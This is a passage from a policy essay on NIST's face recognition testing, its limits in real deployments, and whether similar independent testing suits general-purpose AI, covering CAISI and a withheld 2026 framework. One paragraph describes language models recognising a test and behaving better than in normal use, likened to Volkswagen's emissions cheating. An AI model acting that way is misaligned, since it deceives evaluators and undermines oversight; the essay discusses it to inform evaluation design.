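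To isolate the test's effect, a researcher would have to compare developers that entered with similar ones that did not, using the same photos. NIST has no scores for the second group.

### What happens with a real camera

A technology evaluation starts with existing photos. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also tests the earlier steps in its Biometric Technology Rallies, scenario evaluations in which volunteers walk past cameras at a test facility in Maryland. In the second rally, companies had five seconds to screen each volunteer over a distance of eight feet, according to FedScoop's *Biometrics are pushed to improve as DHS, NIST continue to test algorithms*. In the first, in 2018, some systems failed to capture a reading as much as 20% of the time, a problem that even a perfect matching algorithm could not fix.

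In its 2022 rally, DHS measured camera errors separately from algorithm errors. It combined four camera systems with ten matching algorithms and sent 575 volunteers through in groups of two and four while others walked past. For groups of two, the best combination identified 97.4% of people, the median 93% and the worst 64.4%. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* attributes about 97% of the errors to the cameras and about 3% to the algorithms. If that split held for the median combination, its algorithm would account for only about 0.2 percentage points of its 7% error rate. Paying more for a slightly better algorithm would have gained a buyer almost nothing compared with choosing a better camera.

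Demographic differences also varied with the equipment. In the 2021 rally, the median system did worse for women, Black volunteers and people with darker skin. In 2022, most of the 17 camera-algorithm combinations that identified at least 95% of volunteers in pairs did better for women than for men, and one camera gave better results for darker-skinned people with every algorithm.

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested a different use, proving identity online. The US General Services Administration recruited 3,991 participants across the country. Each participant used their own phone to photograph an identity card and take a selfie for each of five commercial products, in random order. The products checked the document, compared the faces and tested whether the selfie showed a live person.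 The researchers counted a false negative whenever a product rejected a genuine person at any of these steps.

To judge whether a difference between groups might be due to chance, the researchers drew repeated random samples from their own participants and recorded how far the group error rates moved. From this they calculated a margin around each product's overall rate, and they called a product inequitable if any group fell outside it. They gave the products code names:

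| Product | False negative rate | Range within the margin | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, below |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black participants and those with the darkest skin tones, above |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

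Even the best product rejected about one genuine person in ten, compared with one in 93 for Iris ID's algorithm on NIST's border photos. Three of the five products used matching algorithms that NIST had tested, but the study does not break down the errors by step. Much of the difference may therefore come from the document checks or poor selfies, though a rejection has the same effect on someone claiming a government benefit whatever the cause.

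Badger could have rejected 22% of one group and 7% of another and still have counted as "equitable." Hedgehog passed although it rejected more than half of all participants. The study left out people who gave up partway through, although they may have had more trouble with the technology. It also did not measure how often the products accepted impostors.

### Police searches and wrongful arrests

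Police often search with pictures from security cameras, which are much worse than mugshots. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification*, Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues (2023) tested three open-source algorithms on photos of about 26,400 people. They used each person's most recent photo to search a set of older ones, then repeated the search after blurring the recent photo or reducing its resolution. The algorithms rarely ranked the wrong person first with the original photos, but did so far more often once the blur or loss of detail passed a certain point. Beyond that point, error rates differed much more between women and men than between African Americans and white people.

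Bhatta and colleagues call these errors false positives, but NIST would count them as false negatives because the right person was in the gallery and did not come first. The study is therefore compatible with NIST's finding that poor photos mainly increase false negatives. The label matters little to a detective, who sees the wrong person at the top of the list either way.

The software's suggestion can influence how similar two faces look to the human reviewer who is supposed to catch such mistakes, according to research that the Bipartisan Policy Center describes. Telling reviewers that the algorithm makes errors reduces the effect. No standard independent test measures how much people defer to the software, so a buyer cannot look up this part of a system's error rate.

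Face recognition errors contributed to the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, both Black men. Detroit police believed Williams had committed a crime after the technology misidentified him, Fortune (2020) reported. The city's police chief, James Craig, blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" rather than the technology. In New Jersey, police arrested Parks based on a false match and held him in jail for ten days. Gerchick and Cagle write that the police overlooked obvious evidence of his innocence.

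Craig had reason to defend a tool his department was using, but he was right that a wrong candidate need not lead to an arrest. Someone also has to treat the candidate as a suspect and neglect other evidence. A more accurate algorithm would make wrong candidates less common but would not correct the police work that follows. Virginia's 2022 act addressed the police work by forbidding police to use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. Police departments publish too little about their searches for anyone to know how often they lead to wrongful arrests.

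### Testing on one's own photos

*Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2021 Stanford article by Ho, Black and colleagues, explains in general terms why laboratory scores may not carry over to new settings. The photos can differ from those in the test, and people can act on the output differently. An algorithm that does well on clear, well-lit pictures may do badly on video from a police body camera.

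NIST's own results also show that accuracy depends on the photos. In April 2023, 233 of 503 one-to-one algorithms were more than 99% accurate when they compared a carefully posed photo with a visa photo, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. None reached 99% when they compared an unposed photo with one from a kiosk. In one-to-many search, 45 of 105 algorithms exceeded 99% on a gallery of 1.6 million good mugshots, but only three did so when the gallery grew to 3 million and at least 12 years separated the photos. A company's claim of "99% accuracy in NIST testing" may therefore be true only for the easiest of these tasks.

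Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs* describes two vendors' complaints that the test does not cover what they sell. Oosto, which makes video surveillance software, argued that even NIST's "wild" photos are clearer than real surveillance footage and that the test did not measure whether software could pick a person out of a crowd. FaceTec objected that NIST tests only flat images and so cannot assess its three-dimensional face scans. Both companies benefit if buyers rely less on the rankings, but their factual points are sound. NIST has since run a video evaluation, in 2024, and it also tests software that detects presentation attacks, but three-dimensional systems still need another kind of test.

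In the 2019 demographic study, Grother and colleagues had already told system owners to know their own algorithm and to measure its accuracy on their own images, perhaps with a testing laboratory's help. This advice is a good answer to the Stanford argument about photos, and Ho and colleagues recommend much the same. It also answers many of Oosto's complaints, because a shop can test software on footage from its own cameras. It would help with the ACLU's concern about false positives if owners measured them separately for each group.

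Following the advice can require photos of many people. To be 95% confident that a false match rate is below one in a million, an owner would need about 3 million comparisons with no false matches, assuming the comparisons were independent. Photos of 2,450 people would provide that many pairs, which is feasible for a driver's license office. But to check ten demographic groups, the owner would need about 2,450 people in each. Measuring false non-matches requires two photos of the same person, and even with nearly 4,000 volunteers, the study by Fatima and colleagues had margins of error of 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points.

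Police also often do not know who is in a surveillance picture, so they cannot tell whether the software was right. Many departments lack the means as well. Among the Virginia departments that had never considered face recognition, 67 cited a lack of money and 37 a lack of staff. The Policing Project proposes that NIST test algorithms on surveillance images, that a scenario program simulate police investigations, and that agencies get a standard procedure for testing their systems in use. At present, vendors and their customers often keep the results of such tests private.

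Better testing would not answer the ACLU's most basic objection. Gerchick and Cagle argue that a perfectly accurate system would still be dangerous, because a government could use it to follow people to a protest or a doctor. Ho and colleagues note that higher accuracy strengthens concerns about surveillance. Measuring error rates cannot settle whether police should have such a system, because that is a question about power and privacy.

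### The source of the training photos

Accuracy tests also cannot show how a developer obtained its training data. Ever AI, the start-up that gained customers through its NIST ranking, belonged to Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a settlement with the company. The commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them. Everalbum had also used faces from users' photos to develop the technology it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos in question and the algorithms it had developed with them.

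NIST does not ask developers for their training data, so it could not detect any of this. The conduct may even have improved Ever AI's ranking, since more training photos tend to make an algorithm more accurate, however the developer acquired them. In August 2020, five months before the settlement, the company was in the top ten of the one-to-one leaderboard under its new name, Paravision.

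## The argument for testing other AI systems in the same way

### Who cites the face recognition test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has made the most direct appeal to FRVT as a precedent. In its 2023 memo *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST*, it asked Congress to give NIST's AI programs $15 million and 22 positions more than in fiscal year 2023, which would have doubled their staff. Anthropic wrote that with more money, NIST could build a testbed "similar to FRVT" for large language models, the software behind chatbots. NIST would run the testbed centrally, and developers could volunteer their models to catch risks before release and compare them with the state of the art.

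Anthropic called FRVT a "proof point" that testbeds can improve safety and promote innovation as developers compete, but gave no figures to support this. FRVT's record doesn't show whether testing had these effects, because developers switched to neural networks while NIST was testing. Anthropic also had a commercial interest. Its companion post, *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), listed greater public trust and a market for certification among the expected benefits. It added that measurement was no "panacea" and should complement audits and regulation.

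In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) used NIST's 2019 demographic study as an example of a periodic audit. They wanted governments to test commercial systems continuously and publish rankings. NIST has since moved in this direction for face recognition by listing demographic results for each algorithm. Clark worked at Anthropic, and the 2023 memo cites the paper, so the two endorsements are not independent.

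*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites FRVT as a failure, saying that NIST did not measure demographic differences until after Gender Shades, one of the MIT studies of gender classification. This is too harsh, since NIST had given developers demographic results since 2017, a year before Gender Shades. But NIST did not publish its main demographic study until 2019, nineteen years after the first FRVT. An official test can neglect a problem for a long time, so Raji and colleagues want outsiders to be able to investigate too.

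### The argument in four premises

None of these authors sets out the whole argument. Assembled from their work, it has four premises:

1. Buyers of AI systems cannot check what sellers tell them.
2. A public body can be independent of the sellers and hold test data that others lack.
3. Repeated public results change how developers and buyers behave.
4. These conditions hold for general-purpose AI as well as for face recognition.

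If all four are true, governments have good reason to test general-purpose AI much as NIST tests face recognition.

### What buyers can check

Some contracts forbid buyers to test what they buy. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a law school that nearly licensed an AI platform on terms that prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations, so buyers may have more leverage than they expect. Outside researchers have less leverage, and Raji and colleagues report that a New York University team received a cease-and-desist order while studying how Facebook delivers ads.

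Buyers can also misjudge a product they can try. Ho and colleagues describe a randomized trial of a generative AI tool for staff who handle benefit claims in Colorado. The staff liked the tool, but those who used it worked no faster than the control group.

Still, a chatbot is easier to check than a face recognition algorithm. A police force needs thousands of labeled photos to measure a false match rate, while a law firm can give a chatbot some old contracts and look for mistakes. The firm is unlikely to find rare failures this way, and it cannot find out whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The first premise is therefore strongest for rare and dangerous behavior.

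### Independence and data

Studies of other industries support the case for independent testers. In a two-year randomized trial that Raji and colleagues describe, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund paid them than when the audited company did. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient toward companies they had inspected before. NIST avoids the first problem because developers neither choose nor pay it. It reduces the second by calculating scores with scripts.

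General-purpose AI has no equivalent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026). The federation argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Governments test some models too, so "entirely" is an overstatement, but companies do have a conflict of interest when they run the tests or choose who does. The federation proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund independent evaluators, so the government would not have to do all the testing itself.

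The claim about data is weaker. The US government has millions of labeled face photos but no comparable advantage in text, which AI companies have gathered on a huge scale. Anthropic's post also mentions MNIST, a handwriting dataset that helped drive progress in computer vision. But researchers outside NIST created MNIST by remixing NIST's images, because the original training samples came from Census Bureau employees and the test samples from high school students.

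Weapons and cyberattacks are an exception, because government agencies have secret knowledge of them. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, set up a task force with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and other agencies to test models for national security risks. Ho and colleagues write that the task force's status has been unclear since the institute's reorganization in 2025.

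### Whether public results change behavior

IBM updated its software to reduce bias after Gender Shades, according to Whittlestone and Clark. This suggests that publishing test results can lead companies to improve their systems, but in this case a single university study was enough, without a government body or a repeated test.

People may also work to improve the score instead of the product. Ho and colleagues describe how US agencies learned to choose goals they could reliably meet after a 1993 law required them to set performance goals and report on them. Developers in NIST's test cannot choose their own targets, but their focus on overall false negatives suggests that publishing results mainly improves whatever the ranking measures.

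A contest does not guarantee progress either. Amazon held a yearly competition for robots that pick items from shelves, but ended it after three years. Whittlestone and Clark understood that progress had been slower than Amazon had hoped.

Language models already have many public leaderboards, so one more would probably change less than NIST's did in face recognition. A government test could add questions that developers have not seen and an operator with no commercial interest in the results.

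### How a language model differs from a face algorithm

Many questions about language models, such as how persuasive or how risky an answer is, have no agreed correct label, whereas two photos either show the same person or don't. Raters disagreed in ARIA, a NIST pilot that tested seven AI applications with 51 red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, and 19 field testers. Experts then annotated the results. According to Ho and colleagues, field testers rated one application's "validity risk" at 5.00 out of 10, while the annotators rated it at 3.58. For another application, the annotators' rating was 3.52 and the red teamers' was 2.24. NIST considers it useful to see where such groups disagree, but anyone building a leaderboard would have to decide whose ratings to use.

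A face algorithm gives one score for each pair of photos. A language model's result depends on the wording of the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much computing time and how many attempts it gets. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of succeeding at a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 64% in 20 attempts and 92% in 50. All three figures correctly describe the same model. For a dangerous task, the figure that matters is the success rate a determined user could achieve, and a tester who fails to get a dangerous result may not have tried hard enough.

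A language model may also recognize a test. NIST's photos look like any others, but a prompt can contain signs that the setting is artificial, and the model may then behave better than it would in normal use. Similarly, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run cleaner during emissions tests. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals, which patients found cleaner during inspection periods.

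Keeping the test secret is harder with language models than with face recognition. Face recognition developers send NIST their software, but a company may be unwilling to hand over its best language model, which is one of its most valuable assets. If NIST instead sends questions to the company's servers, the company can record them. NIST then has to rely on the company's promise not to use them.

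Ho and colleagues note that models reach near-perfect scores on existing benchmarks, which then no longer distinguish between them. When face algorithms improve, NIST can make its test harder by demanding a lower false match rate or using worse photos from its large stock, but experts need time to write and check new questions for a language model. Companies and universities have so far produced such benchmarks faster than the government has. The 2021 paper's system of continuous monitoring would also have to keep up with models that developers update often, while FRTE accepts one submission every four months.

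### Starting with narrow tasks

One reply is to begin with tasks that have checkable answers. NIST started such a program in July 2026, more than three years after Anthropic's memo. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes voluntary tests on sequestered data, as in FRTE. The first three tasks use vision-language models, which process both images and text, to analyze images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* list the material as quantum dots, genomics data and video events.

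AITE also addresses the shortage of government data. Outside organizations can submit their own proprietary datasets (Bordoloi, 2026). A hospital or laboratory could in principle provide test data that no AI developer has seen, but the tester would depend on that organization to label the data correctly and keep it secret.

The program is still small, and its first phase will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models, according to Executive Gov. Its first tasks also do not test for the problem Anthropic raised in 2023, harmful behavior that emerges unpredictably in open-ended systems, since a high score in genomics would be little evidence of whether a model gives dangerous advice.

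Other objections have partial answers. A tester can publish the prompts, tools and computing budget with each score, and report results for several budgets, much as NIST can report error rates at several thresholds. Whittlestone and Clark suggest that officials set the goals and keep control of the core data while universities and companies do some of the work, to avoid the slowness of government. No similar technique reliably prevents a model from recognizing a test, although realistic tasks should make recognition harder.

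### CAISI in late 2026

The US government's main center for testing advanced AI works very differently from FRTE. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ho and colleagues write that the center's focus has narrowed toward the capabilities of adversaries' AI. In slides from March 2026, NIST listed its focus areas as supporting AI adoption in the US economy, encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and keeping American AI secure. The list did not include comparing products for buyers. A center that promotes American AI also has a reason to avoid publishing bad results about it.

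CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). An executive order of September 29 directed NIST to adopt the term "super intelligence", and by late October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The same Associated Press investigation, in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), found that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This weakens the second premise, since a public body that is independent of companies may not be independent of politicians.

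Some test material still reaches the public through a partner. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Agencies can use the benchmark to test models, but it does not replace published results from the center itself.

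### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. Although the order disclaims any licensing requirement, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

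The White House finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. In September the government released 132 pages of records, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

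The nonprofit then narrowed its request to four items, including the framework's text, its legal basis and the identity of its "trusted partners". On October 30 the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

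The government has good reason to hide test questions about how to make a weapon, but FRTE shows that a tester can keep the test items secret and still publish the entry rules, the method and the results.

| | FRTE | CAISI and the 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Developers send compiled software for NIST to run | The government gets access to top models up to 30 days before release |
| Test items | Hidden photos, public method | Framework text withheld; a partner has published one benchmark |
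| Publication | Error rates under each developer's name | CAISI has stopped publishing its research |
| Entry rules | Public, and open to developers worldwide | Not public |
| Legal force | None of its own, though contracts and laws can require a result | Voluntary, but the government has used export controls to have models withdrawn |

Early access does have one advantage over FRTE, because it lets the government find a danger before the public gets the model. But the third premise, that public results change behavior, does not apply if the government doesn't publish its findings. Buyers cannot use unpublished findings to compare models, and outside researchers cannot check them.

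### A regulator instead of a test

A more demanding alternative is to require approval before use. *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Wild* (Learned-Miller, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2020) proposed a federal office for face recognition modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and medical devices. A grant to the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group that campaigns against harmful AI, supported the paper.

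A manufacturer would state what its product is for, and the office would classify that use by risk and decide whether to approve it. Manufacturers would have to report errors and harms for the riskier uses. In one of the paper's examples, approval for a clinic to use software that screens faces for signs of an overactive thyroid would not allow anyone to use it for another purpose. Learned-Miller and colleagues considered better national testing standards but judged them insufficient on their own because benchmarks cannot capture every setting in which people use the technology.

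Such an office could keep a bad product off the market, which FRTE cannot do, and it could do so under published rules, unlike the 2026 framework.

Lin's *Regulating Facial Recognition Technology to Protect Civil Rights* proposed requiring face recognition vendors to pass NIST's test before selling to federal agencies. The proposal resembles Virginia's former rule and would share its main difficulty, which is choosing a pass mark that covers false positives and demographic gaps.

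Learned-Miller and colleagues thought their approach might suit other kinds of AI but left that question for later. The idea of an intended use is hard to apply to a chatbot that the same person may ask for a recipe, legal advice and computer code. A regulator could instead approve particular uses, such as advising patients, but that would not address a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

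A regulator would also need good evidence. Raji and colleagues observe that the FDA has struggled with medical AI and has relied largely on companies' own benchmarks, which use limited past data. An approval office without independent tests would face the same problem as the buyers in the first premise. Tests like NIST's could supply some of this evidence, and error reports could reveal failures that appear only in use. Raji and colleagues cite research in which reports of side effects helped predict safety problems with new vaccines. But people can report an error only if they know an AI system was involved, and Learned-Miller and colleagues warn that people affected by face recognition often do not.
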